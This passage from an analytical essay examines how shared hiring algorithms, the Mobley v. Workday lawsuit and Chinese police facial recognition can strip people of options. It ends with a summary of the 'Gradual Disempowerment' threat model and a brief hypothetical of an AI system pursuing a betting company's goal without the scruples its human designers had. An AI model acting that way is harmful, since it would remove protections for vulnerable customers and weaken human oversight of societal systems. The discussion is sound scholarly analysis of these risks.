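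The number of jobs filled is the wrong total for judging whether someone has lost an option, because Ben's job doesn't give Cara any way to get one. Hedden and Raghavan would reply that she had the same chance as everyone else before anyone built the algorithm. If all rankings are equally likely, a shared ranking puts her last in 2 of 6 cases, and two separate rankings leave her jobless in 12 of 36, so her risk is one in three either way. That is correct before the ranking exists, but once the firms have adopted it, she has no chance at either of them. Applying to a third or fourth firm that uses it won't help unless the firms have more vacancies than better-ranked candidates can fill.

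They similarly argue that an applicant who fails the screening still had a chance beforehand, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs had a chance of the title when the season began. The comparison works for someone about to play the pymetrics games for the first time, but less well for her next application, because pymetrics will assess it using results she can no longer change.

### Whether exclusion is worse when the same people suffer it

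Suppose twenty people compete every year for ten one-year jobs. Over five years, they spend a total of fifty years out of work, however the jobs are assigned. If a fixed ranking decides, the same ten people are out of work for all five years. If the jobs are assigned at random each year, each person is out of work half the time on average and has about a 3% chance of being out of work for all five years.

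The concentrated pattern is probably worse. Long unemployment uses up savings, damages health and makes employers less willing to interview someone, so a fifth year without work probably does more harm than a first. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) also argue on moral grounds that missing out on one job doesn't injure a person's autonomy if she has a reasonable range of others, but someone whom every employer turns away can't choose an occupation or take part in society as an equal. They accept that some people must miss out everywhere when applicants outnumber jobs, but they object to a single hierarchy determining who those people are across a whole sector.

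Hedden and Raghavan answer that a decent algorithm would not keep the same ranking for five years, because it would account for new qualifications and recent work, and people would move up and down. The same person can also be left without a job repeatedly when firms use separate algorithms. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C, another ranks them C, B, A, and each hires its first choice. A and C get jobs. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B is still without a job.

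The number of algorithms doesn't determine whether applicants take turns getting bad results. The important factors are how long a bad result lasts and how much an applicant can do about it. Hedden and Raghavan regard a system that scores people once and shares the score among employers as a caricature, but pymetrics comes fairly close for 330 days at a time. During that period, an applicant can take a course, get advice or gain six months' experience without changing her game results. She can play again after 330 days, so the loss is temporary, but that is a long time to be out of work.

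It also matters whether the ranking is accurate. If it reflects ability, Cara's repeated rejection may be hard on her but not unfair, and a lottery would sometimes give her a job that Ben would do better. If it contains errors, a shared algorithm repeats them at every firm, whereas a single prejudiced manager would be unlikely to keep someone out of more than one job. Hedden and Raghavan cite the case of Kyle Behm, which the writer Cathy O'Neil made widely known. Behm applied for one job after another without success, then learned that the employers all used the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

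### What employers and vendors could do instead

Creel argues that people excluded by a shared algorithm can reasonably object to it only if an affordable alternative would reduce exclusion rather than shift it to others. When the number of jobs is fixed, changing how applicants are chosen can't reduce the number who miss out in any one round. But an alternative could still spread the losses over time or prevent mistaken rejections.

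One response is to wait for better algorithms. Toups and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this would help, based on three years of tests on commercial AI services that recognise speech, facial expressions and the tone of a text. When one service improved, only about 10% of its corrections were in cases that all its competitors had got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected. Most of the improvement therefore went to people whom at least one other service already handled correctly.

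Another possible remedy is to combine many algorithms into one. In simulations by Hedden and Raghavan, firms that each used their own independent estimates hired better people than firms that shared a single estimate, because a candidate whom one firm underrated could impress another. But firms that shared the average of all the estimates did best. Averaging would reduce mistaken rejections, but someone whom the average ranks last would still be last everywhere. It may also be impractical, as Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge, because it requires collecting the judgment of every firm's hiring managers, and employers bought the software to avoid that work.

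Firms may not choose the best arrangement on their own, either. Hedden and Raghavan describe an earlier model by Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan in which two firms can each use their own method or a slightly more accurate shared one. Each firm does better with the shared method whatever the other does, but when both use it, they hire weaker candidates on average than if both had kept their own. This is similar to the case of the ten banks. The loss in the model is modest, and a firm can profit by hiring good people its competitors overlook, which should limit how bad a shared algorithm can become for employers. That incentive doesn't protect applicants whom employers lose nothing by rejecting.

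Creel's preferred remedy is to randomize some decisions. If each employer sent a recruiter a random 5% of the applications its software rejected, someone who submitted 20 applications and was rejected by every model would have a 64% chance of a person reading at least one of them. For an average pymetrics position, this would add about 50 applications to the roughly 1,400 that the software recommends. Bana also advises employers to let a random group through and see how those people turn out, because an employer who never meets the people its software rejects can't discover the software's mistakes.

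Hedden and Raghavan object that having an application read is worth little to someone who still doesn't get the job. That is fair, and no one has measured how many of these applicants would be hired. But someone with Behm's problem needs a recruiter who doesn't share the algorithm's error. Deliberate randomness is also better than accidental randomness. In July 2026, Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reported tests of two recruitment platforms in which the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. Such noise may occasionally help an applicant pass, but she can't know that trying again would help, and it may equally cause someone to fail who would otherwise have passed.

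Any one employer could restore a small chance at its own jobs by adopting random review. A vendor could do much more by changing the rules for all its clients at once, for instance letting people replay the games after a month. This makes a monoculture easier to repair than the housing market Sandy faced. Hedden and Raghavan also argue in its favour that discrimination is easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many. The pymetrics study partly supports them, since the researchers could compare 156 employers only because one company held all the records.

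Applicants have fewer ways to protect themselves. Bana suggests applying to employers with different screening systems and using acquaintances, since a referral sometimes bypasses the software. But applicants usually learn which system an employer uses only when they reach it, and people without contacts can't get a referral. The law offers limited help. Discrimination claims, such as the one against another software company in Mobley v. Workday, depend on traits like race, age or disability, and someone whom every model rejects because of how she pops virtual balloons may have no such claim. Regulators also can't easily see how often this happens. American companies report the make-up of their workforce each year, but those reports don't follow an applicant from one employer to the next. Vendors have records that do, and pymetrics voluntarily shared its own.

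## Mobley v. Workday and the limits of individual legal claims

Derek Mobley says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use software from Workday, a Californian maker of human resources systems, and that they rejected him every time. He is a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, according to the law blog Labor and Employment Law Insights. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its AI tools disadvantaged applicants because of their race, age or disability. No earlier lawsuit had challenged AI screening software so broadly, according to the Reuters report *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026).

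Mobley's rejections look too numerous to be chance, but they don't by themselves show that Workday's software discriminated against him. Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports testimony, cited by the plaintiffs, that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers. If every application had that average chance, about 1 in 13, roughly one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would get no offers. But applicants differ, and someone who applies for unsuitable jobs will fail more often whatever software the employer uses. The plaintiffs therefore also point out that some rejections came within hours, and that Mobley's CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, from which a program could infer his race.

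### Who makes the decision

The dispute is mainly about three features. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. Spotlight grades how well an application meets the employer's requirements, and Fetch suggests past applicants for open jobs. Mobley also objects to a "connector", which he alleges brings in the pymetrics games and learns to favour people who resemble the employer's existing staff. Workday's lawyers describe the connector as a bridge to other companies' AI.

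Workday denies that any of this amounts to a hiring decision. In a statement to Fortune (2025), it said that its customers keep full control of hiring and that its AI evaluates only qualifications, without using or identifying race, age or disability. Customers can also turn the features on or off, or ignore them.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose. She also rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, as the law firm Akin Gump explains in *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). But she found it plausible that employers had delegated part of their job to Workday, which would make it their *agent*. That left a claim of *disparate impact*, which means that a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or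 not anyone intended it to. To succeed, the plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, identify a practice and prove that it caused the disparity.

Lin illustrated the limits of the agency theory with a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by age in Excel and refuses to interview the older ones, the maker of Excel isn't liable. Workday might be, because it allegedly recommends some candidates and rejects others using its own methods. In practice, the software's influence depends on how much the recruiter relies on its ratings. A recruiter who has 2,000 applications and opens only those rated "strong" has let the software reject the rest.

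### Why it matters whether the software scored someone

In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval to a *collective action* on the age claim, which lets people in a similar position join a single lawsuit. She explains the decision in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). The collective is open to people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020, provided that:

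- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application;
- the result was not a recommendation to hire them; and
- the employer received that result, or Workday rejected the application automatically.

Without the first condition, the members would have little in common, because they applied for different jobs at different companies with different qualifications. If the same AI system assessed them all, statistics about its effects can serve as evidence for everyone. But if an employer had turned the AI off and a recruiter rejected the application, the applicant can't join on the basis of that application, even if the recruiter was unfair, because Workday's AI played no part in the rejection.

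Members don't have to show that they would have got the job. For an injunction (a court order to stop the practice), they need only show that they had to compete on an unequal footing and intend to apply through Workday again. Claims for money may require more. This injury differs from losing an option, which means no longer having any real chance of it. A 50-year-old with three job offers may have suffered the injury because the software marked her down for a fourth job. Someone rejected by every employer may have no such injury if the software treats all age groups alike.

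Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period, so a notice could invite hundreds of millions of people to sue. Lin answered that the breadth of the alleged discrimination was no reason to withhold notice. The only legal effect of preliminary approval is that potential members receive a notice. They had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to Employment Law Worldview, and more than 15,000 did.

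### The rulings and filings of 2026

On 22 June 2026, Lin let the plaintiffs pursue claims under California's anti-discrimination law. Workday had argued that this law doesn't protect people outside California who apply for jobs elsewhere, but Lin disagreed because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in California. She added that Workday would be liable for its own part in any discrimination, whether or not its customers were liable (Maatman, Brown and Underwood of the law firm Duane Morris, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). She dismissed an Asian American applicant's race claim because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

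On 14 September, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action, which would cover claims besides the age collective's. Workday responded on 10 November with two filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In one, Workday opposes the classes, which it says would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers, and calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that a court would have to examine its role job by job, because two different companies built the three features using different data and each customer configures them for itself.

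In the other filing, Workday asks Lin to break up the age collective. It argues that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 members, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. The data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert did not analyse age. The expert also declined to give an opinion on causation.

Workday also compares the outcomes in the plaintiffs' own declarations. The plaintiffs applied to 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and to nearly 500 that had not, and they report rejection or silence from both groups. This suggests that the features can't explain most of their failures, but it can't show that the features did no harm. If a feature halved someone's chance of an offer from 4% to 2%, she would fail 98 times in 100 instead of 96, a difference she could hardly notice from her own applications.

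No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, whether the company acted as any employer's agent, or how many of the 15,000 its AI scored. The hearing on 9 March 2027 concerns whether applicants may sue as a group, and Workday could win or lose it whether or not its tools discriminate.

### Rejection for a reason the law doesn't cover

Even a complete victory for Mobley would do little for people whom software rejects for reasons unrelated to race, sex, age or disability. It isn't always obvious whether a reason is related to one of these traits. Another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, alleges that software can treat medical leave or a pattern of treatment and recovery as a sign of illness. Her claim involves asthma and surviving cancer, according to HR Dive, and Lin allowed it to proceed in June.

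Suppose two applicants each have a year missing from their CV. One spent it in chemotherapy and the other working on a novel. If software marks both down for the gap at every employer they try, they suffer the same exclusion, but only the cancer survivor has an obvious claim under disability law. The novelist might well be a good employee, but to use discrimination law he would have to show that the penalty for gaps falls more heavily on a protected group to which he belongs.

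The requirement to show a group disparity also makes systemic rejection hard to challenge. An algorithm could reject the same 5% of Black applicants and the same 5% of white applicants at every employer, leaving no disparity in rejection rates between the groups. The result would be as bad for those applicants as if the software were biased.

A different kind of law may help some of them. In January 2026, applicants sued another hiring platform, Eightfold AI, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims*. They allege that Eightfold compiled reports on them and used the reports to rank them. The Act requires companies to check such information for accuracy, disclose it and correct disputed data, whether or not the applicant belongs to a protected group. If the courts accept the argument,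 it could help someone whose file wrongly records a gap, but the novelist would have nothing to correct because his gap is real.

### How far suing together helps

Smuha gives three reasons why the law fails people if it relies on them to enforce their rights individually: the *knowledge gap* problem, the *threshold* problem and the *egocentrism* problem. The Workday case shows that collective litigation can do a lot about the threshold problem, but much less about the other two.

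The threshold problem is that a harm may be too small to justify the cost of challenging it. For example, suppose bias lowers a woman's chance of getting each job by one percentage point, and a job would be worth $20,000 to her. She loses $200 per application on average, or $10,000 over 50 applications. If expert evidence costs $1 million, she can't sensibly sue alone, but 15,000 people with the same loss have $150 million at stake between them. They need the court's permission to sue together, however. If Lin breaks up the collective, each member must proceed individually and faces the threshold problem again.

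People often don't know that an AI system has harmed them, and can't prove it if they suspect it. Experts cite this knowledge gap as one reason there have been so few lawsuits over hiring software, according to Claims Journal. Collective litigation helps somewhat, because the court can have notices sent to people who would otherwise never have heard of the case. A lawsuit also lets plaintiffs demand documents, but in Mobley the results have been mixed.

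In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over the data from its bias tests. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that the data was confidential because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the tests to give legal advice. The three lawyers advise other companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that it can be confidential too. If many companies follow this advice, applicants will learn less about the tests, even if companies run more of them.

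Beeler also ruled that Workday doesn't control the applicant data it stores for its customers, because it has no right to obtain the data on demand. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. She did order Workday to produce documents about its own workforce, since it uses the same tools in its own hiring. Workday has published a summary of a bias test in *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight*. The test compared candidates with Workday's own job requirements, so it can't show how Spotlight affects applicants to other employers, who may configure it differently.

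Workday argues that most members can't prove it scored them. That may be because the AI scored few of them, or because they couldn't get the records. Evidence about many of them probably exists. Workday told the court in 2025 that it can see which customers have turned on AI features and, if a customer agrees, can look up an applicant's Skills Match rating. Applicants have no such access.

The egocentrism problem arises when people accept a harmful practice because they gain from it, or think they do. Smuha's main example is consent to the use of personal data in exchange for a service. Consent hasn't been central to the Workday rulings, but a similar problem arises in hiring. An applicant whom the software rates "strong" has little reason to object to it, and a plaintiff may prefer a cash settlement to a change in the software. Suing as a group doesn't remove these motives. However, an injunction,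 which the plaintiffs have requested along with money, could still help people who never joined the suit.

Smuha also describes how hard it is to assign responsibility when many people and organisations contribute to a harm. Workday's defence illustrates this, since more than 11,500 organisations use its software and Workday says their recruiters make the decisions. To the extent that Workday is right, the applicants' losses resemble a structural problem, and a judgment against one company can do less about them.

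### Remedies borrowed from environmental law

Pollution raises similar difficulties. Each discharge may do little damage, and the people it harms may live far away or not know about it. Environmental law therefore doesn't leave enforcement entirely to the victims, and Smuha recommends three of its methods for AI:

- *Public oversight* means that authorities enforce standards and that developers assess a project's effects before it goes ahead, with a chance for the public to comment.
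- *Public monitoring* means that an independent body, like the European Environment Agency, collects and publishes information about effects on society.
- *Procedural rights* let anyone obtain information, take part in decisions and challenge unlawful ones in court, without proving that they suffered harm themselves.

She designed the procedural rights mainly for AI that public authorities use, but thinks they might extend to private companies whose systems significantly affect society, as long as business secrets are protected. Hiring software used by most large employers seems a reasonable candidate, although companies would object to outsiders commenting on how they recruit.

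Smuha welcomed the public oversight in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act, but found that it included no monitoring of effects on society and no procedural rights. The EU's 2024 Act goes further in some respects. It classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk.

| Smuha's remedy | What it could mean for hiring software | What the AI Act provides |
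|---|---|---|
| Public oversight | Enforceable standards and a published impact assessment, open to comment | Standards, human oversight and fines, but vendors generally certify themselves and most private employers need no impact assessment |
| Public monitoring | An agency that tracks how often the same people fail everywhere | A public register of systems and reports of serious incidents, but no tracking of applicants across employers |
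| Procedural rights without proof of harm | Anyone can get information, comment and go to court | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to an authority, but there is no general right to comment or sue |

The Act also requires employers to tell applicants when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Applicants could keep this notice as evidence that the employer used AI, which would narrow the knowledge gap that the Workday plaintiffs face. In some cases, people seriously affected by a decision can also ask the employer to explain the system's role. But none of these duties helps applicants yet, because the EU has postponed the rules for hiring systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

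Even once they apply, the rules will mostly address one system or one employer at a time. Ten employers could each use software that meets every standard, and each could truthfully tell the novelist that it marked him down for the gap in his CV. No authority would be required to check whether all ten had done so. An agency of the kind Smuha proposes could check this if it had the power to demand vendors' records. She warns that AI's effects on society are often harder to measure than an oil spill. That is true of damage to democracy or the rule of law, but systemic rejection is easier to count, as the pymetrics study showed.

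## Facial recognition and the ability to protest in China

Unlike applying for a job, protesting works only if enough people take part, so a government can take the option away from many people by keeping a few of them at home. Chinese police forces may have done this with facial recognition. Most of the losses in the earlier cases were side effects, but here the state buys the technology partly to stop people from acting together.

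### Safety in numbers

Large crowds protect protesters because police can arrest only so many people at once. If a local force can detain 50 people, each member of a crowd of 5,000 runs a 1% risk of arrest. If 4,000 of them stay at home, the risk for everyone else rises to 5%, which may persuade more people to do the same.

Facial recognition weakens this protection even if everyone comes. Privacy International's *Facial recognition changes power balance of protests* explains that protesters can no longer rely on anonymity or on being in a group too large to arrest, because police can find them at home later. A force that visits 50 homes a day could reach 1,500 people in a month, or 30% of the crowd of 5,000. Moscow police have also reportedly used the technology to arrest people who might be on their way to a protest.

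The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed choices that depend on other people's choices in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's *threshold* is the number of others who must join in before she will.

Suppose 100 people want to protest against the closure of a hospital. Ten will go whatever anyone else does. The eleventh will go if ten others do, the twelfth if eleven others do, and so on up to the hundredth, who needs ninety-nine. All 100 march. Then the police install facial recognition, and two of the first ten, who work for the government, decide to stay at home. That leaves eight, which isn't enough for the eleventh person, so she stays at home too, as do the twelfth and everyone after. The protest has shrunk from 100 people to eight, although the cameras directly deterred only two.

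The two government workers stayed away because of what the police might do to them. The other ninety lost the option to protest because the crowd they all depended on stayed too small, and they would have lost it even if no camera had recorded them. A slight increase in caution could have the same effect. If all of the first ten came but each of the other ninety needed one more person than before, the crowd would stop at ten.

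Real crowds are probably less fragile. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in who belongs to the group. In the example, a few people who turned up on impulse could start the crowd growing again.

An experiment in Hong Kong also provides evidence against the assumption that people are more likely to protest when they expect more others to join. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as strategic games*, told some people how many others planned to attend the next day's protest against the authorities. Those who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to go, and those who learned that it would be lower became more likely to. If people generally behave like this, deterring a few protesters would bring out others to replace them. But the experiment took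 place within an established protest movement, and thirty unpaid workers outside a factory may have more reason to worry about being alone.

### How police responded to unrest

David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, of the Hong Kong team, also worked on *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of facial recognition and protest. It examines whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy the technology, and whether the technology then reduces unrest.

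They took 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database built from news reports. Only about a quarter were protests. The rest were demands, such as for aid or a change of policy, and threats, such as to boycott. To find the purchases, they searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for any signed with one of 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms. They then compared unrest in each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, with purchases by police and other security agencies there, using data for each three-month period.

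Simply comparing places with more and less unrest could mislead, because a fast-changing local economy might increase both unrest and police budgets. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. Suppose protests are breaking out around China, and people in two similar cities are ready to join in. A thunderstorm keeps people indoors in one city, so only the other has a protest. The storm is unrelated to either city's politics or budget, so if police in the city with the protest then buy more facial recognition, the protest is probably the cause. The researchers used a statistical procedure to choose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather variables, which were combined with one another and with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere that day.

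Police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, mostly in the following quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the figures vary), purchases rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the simple comparison and by 0.35 to 0.38 in the comparison based on weather. The weather-based estimate depends on how the data are randomly divided, and the median across 100 divisions was 0.24, so the lower figures seem more reliable.

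Stating the effect in standard deviations makes it look bigger than it is. The average prefecture had 2.4 episodes of unrest a quarter, but one standard deviation was 18.5 because unrest was concentrated in a few places. In the simple comparison, police bought about one extra contract for every 27 episodes.

They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments hired fewer new officers, and a larger share of the recruits had desk jobs. Theorists of gradual disempowerment predict that states will need their citizens less, and this is a small step in that direction.

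### Whether the technology reduced unrest

It is harder to find out whether facial recognition reduces unrest. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so places with more of it could have more unrest even if it works. Beraja and colleagues used the weather again, this time to test whether weather that favours unrest produces less of it in places where the police already have more facial recognition.

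In a prefecture with an average amount of facial recognition, a rise of one standard deviation in favourable weather increased unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. With one standard deviation more facial recognition, the increase was 0.69, about a quarter less. Where police had bought both facial recognition and cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, which makes sense if people fear that the police will identify them.

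The estimate of a quarter is imprecise. By the usual 95% standard, the true reduction could be anything from almost nothing to about half.

Two further tests support the result. AI bought by public bodies outside the security agencies, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect on unrest in favourable weather. This suggests that the reduction isn't just due to well-run or modern local governments, although the uncertainty ranges for security and non-security purchases overlap. Past unrest didn't change the effect of the weather, so the result isn't just due to protesters becoming tired or discouraged.

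### What the contracts did for the firms

Beraja and colleagues also followed the companies that sold the software. They call a contract "politically motivated" if a security agency signed it after a quarter of above-median unrest, though nobody can observe the motive directly. Within two years of its first such contract, a firm had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%, and about five of these were for commercial customers. Firms with these contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contracts came from other public bodies in places with similar levels of unrest.

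Firms may benefit because they gain access to government data as well as money, and can use both to develop products for shops or banks. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that competitors lost out. They conclude that AI and autocracy can strengthen each other, because unrest leads to contracts that pay for better software, which then helps to suppress later unrest. This resembles the loop in Young's account of structure, in which the results of people's actions become the starting conditions for others. Software that a firm developed after protests in one city can restrict people in another city or country.

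The technology may have less effect in the countries that import it than in China. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) attributes the strength of Chinese surveillance to technology combined with the Communist Party's organisation, an organisation that other governments can't buy. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

### Other policing at the same time

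No one controls the weather, but police choose how much facial recognition to buy. The design can therefore show that favourable weather increased unrest less in places with more of the technology, but it can't rule out that other changes in those places explain the difference.

The Diplomat's *Grassroots Protests Are Frequent in Xi Jinping's China* (2022) reports that China also tries to stop protests through a "targeted population" system for people it considers likely activists, and through grid management, which divides neighbourhoods into small areas with workers who monitor households and mediate disputes. Cities now track many of these workers by phone and make them upload live photos to prove that they are on patrol. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) reports that the sociologist Han Zhang studied 51,611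 government contracts and found that protests fell in cities that adopted this monitoring of workers. If the same cities bought facial recognition at about the same time, some of the effect that Beraja and colleagues attribute to AI may be due to better-supervised grid workers. Beraja and colleagues checked that police hiring and local leaders' promotion prospects don't explain their result, but neither check would detect the effect of better supervision.

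According to *Under Watchful Eyes* (Guo, 2024), human agents and digital surveillance both reduced protests, but only the agents made complaints less likely to escalate into unrest. Many neighbourhoods give each agent ten points a month and deduct up to five if residents' complaints turn into collective action.

Weather helps to isolate the effect of unrest on police purchases only if it affects purchases in no other way. Mellon (2025), in *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, doubts that researchers can usually assume this. In a review of 289 studies, Mellon found 194 variables that researchers had linked to weather, any of which might be another way for weather to affect purchases. A flood, for example, could cause protests and also lead a city to replace damaged equipment. Beraja and colleagues accounted for local income and government revenue, and found that weather didn't predict purchases when there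 was no unrest elsewhere. These checks make such an effect less likely but don't rule it out.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The closest later test is *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026. It uses 8.2 million street-view images to map cameras in China and compares the map with the locations of 136,330 protests. Cities with facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras, but camera density alone had no reliable effect on the number of protests in a city. Both findings match those of Beraja and colleagues, who studied far fewer protests and counted cameras differently.

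Cameras did affect where people protested. In the most heavily monitored places, there were fewer protests within 200 metres of the cameras, and perhaps slightly more between 200 and 400 metres away. People seem to have moved a short distance away instead of giving up. The paper suggests that facial recognition has a wider effect because it lets police find organisers before a protest grows. But its finding about cities is a correlation, so other policing could again explain part of it.

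People in China can still protest about some things, despite years of investment in surveillance. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* recorded 5,343 protests and other acts of dissent in 2025, 44% more than in 2024. Many were by workers over unpaid wages. The increase doesn't show that surveillance has no effect, because there might have been even more protests without it, particularly in a weak economy.

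A fall in the count would not show that surveillance works either. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) recorded 846 events from April to June, 45% fewer than a year earlier, but attributes much of the fall to a censorship campaign that began in February. Posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, fell by about half. The same problem could affect *AI-tocracy* if places that bought facial recognition also became better at suppressing news. But Beraja and colleagues found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently, so censorship is unlikely to explain all of their results.

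Plenty of evidence shows that police in democracies use facial recognition around crowds, but there is little on whether it keeps people away. Zalnieriute reports in *Power and Protest* that South Wales Police scanned more than 50,000 faces at mass gatherings between January and August 2019 and identified nine people for arrest. Kava and Karunakaran explain in *Delhi Police's AI surveillance network and why it's under scrutiny* that a petition to the Delhi High Court has challenged police surveillance of a protest in the capital, and that India has no dedicated law governing facial recognition.

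Campaigners say in TechRadar's *The end of anonymous protest* that face scanning deters people from demonstrating. This is plausible, but they don't measure the effect, and Tech Policy Press' *Surveillance Tech Heightens Chilling Effects for Disabled Protestors* concedes that there may not be extensive evidence of the effects on protesters. Meanwhile, the number of demonstrations worldwide has more than tripled in 15 years, according to Storbeck, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) in *How do the increasing use of digital and AI-technology impact protests?* Krakowski (2022) argues in *State Surveillance Can Strengthen Opposition to Authoritarian Regimes* that surveillance may even provoke resistance, though that argument is mainly about secret police.

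### A protest that was prevented and one that nobody wanted

Suppose a factory stops paying its workers, and a month later the news databases show no protest there. At least four things could have happened:

| What happened | Did the workers still want to protest? | Did they lose the option? |
|---|---|---|
| The factory paid the wages | No | Not necessarily |
| Police detained the organisers beforehand | Yes | Yes |
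| A few workers feared identification, and too few remained for the others to join | Yes | Yes |
| They protested, but censors deleted the posts | They did protest | No, but fewer people heard about it |

The weather doesn't fully separate these cases. It seldom changes whether people have a grievance, so a weaker response to favourable weather might mean that police are preventing protests people want. But the response would also weaken if grid workers had already settled the disputes. Guo found that these agents reassure some residents and threaten others. A count of protests would look the same whether an agent helped unpaid workers get their wages or took away their option to protest by frightening them into silence.

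Asking people what they want helps only a little. About 46% of Guo's survey respondents said they had no interest in activities such as petitions or protests, but some may have been afraid to admit an interest. Others may be content now but need to protest next year, when their employer stops paying them, and they could lose the option before then.

If the government stopped using facial recognition on protesters, the people it had deterred would regain the option to protest only if they believed it had stopped, and they have no way to check.

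## Gradual disempowerment: the argument about economies, states and culture

A government that frightens its citizens out of protesting still needs most of them to work. They can slow down or leave, and the officials who watch them can choose to ignore it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) predict that AI will weaken this dependence on people throughout society. In their scenario, AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in one role after another, until people have little influence over economies, states and culture. This happens without any AI system seizing power or anyone planning the outcome. The paper is a theoretical argument and offers no new data. Two of its six authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, later worked on the study of Claude chats, which probably explains why that study ends with a call for research on structural disempowerment.

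### Why societies serve their people at all

Kulveit and colleagues call a societal system, such as a market or a government, *aligned* to the extent that it produces what people want. Some of this alignment is explicit and comes from deliberate choices, such as voting and buying things. The rest is implicit and comes from the system's need for human labour and thought.

Suppose a mayor wants to clear a poor neighbourhood to build a stadium. Residents can vote him out, which is explicit control. But he also needs clerks to draw up the eviction notices, police to enforce them and builders to knock down the houses. If enough of these people refuse or stall, the plan fails before the next election. If software and machines can do this work, he doesn't need to persuade anyone. Residents can still vote him out, but they and their neighbours can no longer stop him by refusing to help. People easily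 overlook this kind of control because every large society so far has had it.

The full argument has six claims:

1. Societal systems serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. They serve people partly because of explicit choices and partly because they need human labour and thought.
3. If AI takes over the labour and thought, both kinds of control weaken.
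4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those outcomes more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If enough of them fail together, humanity permanently loses the ability to command resources and influence events, and perhaps even to keep itself alive.

The argument requires only that people now have some influence they could lose, so it can hold even if they have very little. Many people will think claim 1 overstates that influence, because Sandy had little influence over the housing market and even a large majority of voters often can't get a government to do something specific. The argument depends mostly on claim 3, which means different things in different systems.

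### The economy

Most people get most of their income from work, and this gives them influence. Companies have a reason to make what workers want to buy, and employers have a reason to treat workers tolerably. A nurse who could find another job has a real chance of getting her shifts changed if she threatens to leave. Once machines can do her work for less, threatening to leave won't get her anything, so she has lost an option even if the hospital keeps her on.

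Kulveit and colleagues expect employers to replace people even when they have doubts, because a company that has people check every decision will be slower and more expensive than its rivals. The ten banks were in the same position. If only one hospital kept all its nurses, it would have to charge more than the others and might lose patients or insurers.

As wages shrink, people also lose influence as customers. Suppose a field earns its owner $300 a year in rent when it is used to grow food, and a company offers $3,000 a year to put a data centre on it. The owner will keep renting it out for food only if people will pay ten times as much for its use. People can be outbid in this way without becoming poorer, if others get richer faster.

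For this reason Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people may live well but direct a shrinking part of the economy, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they can't be sure of getting what they need. Suppose people hold 90% of a country's wealth, and AI-run businesses accountable to nobody in particular hold the other 10%. If people's wealth grows by 10% a year and the businesses' wealth by 20%, people will hold only about half of the total after 25 years, although they will be nearly eleven times richer. One of the main disputes is whether such businesses would ever exist.

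Claim 4 is easier to accept because the incentives already exist. A betting company earns most from customers who can't stop. Some of its designers may refuse to target them, quit, or talk to a journalist, which protects those customers without their knowing it. An AI system that pursued the same business goal without scruples would remove that protection.

### The state

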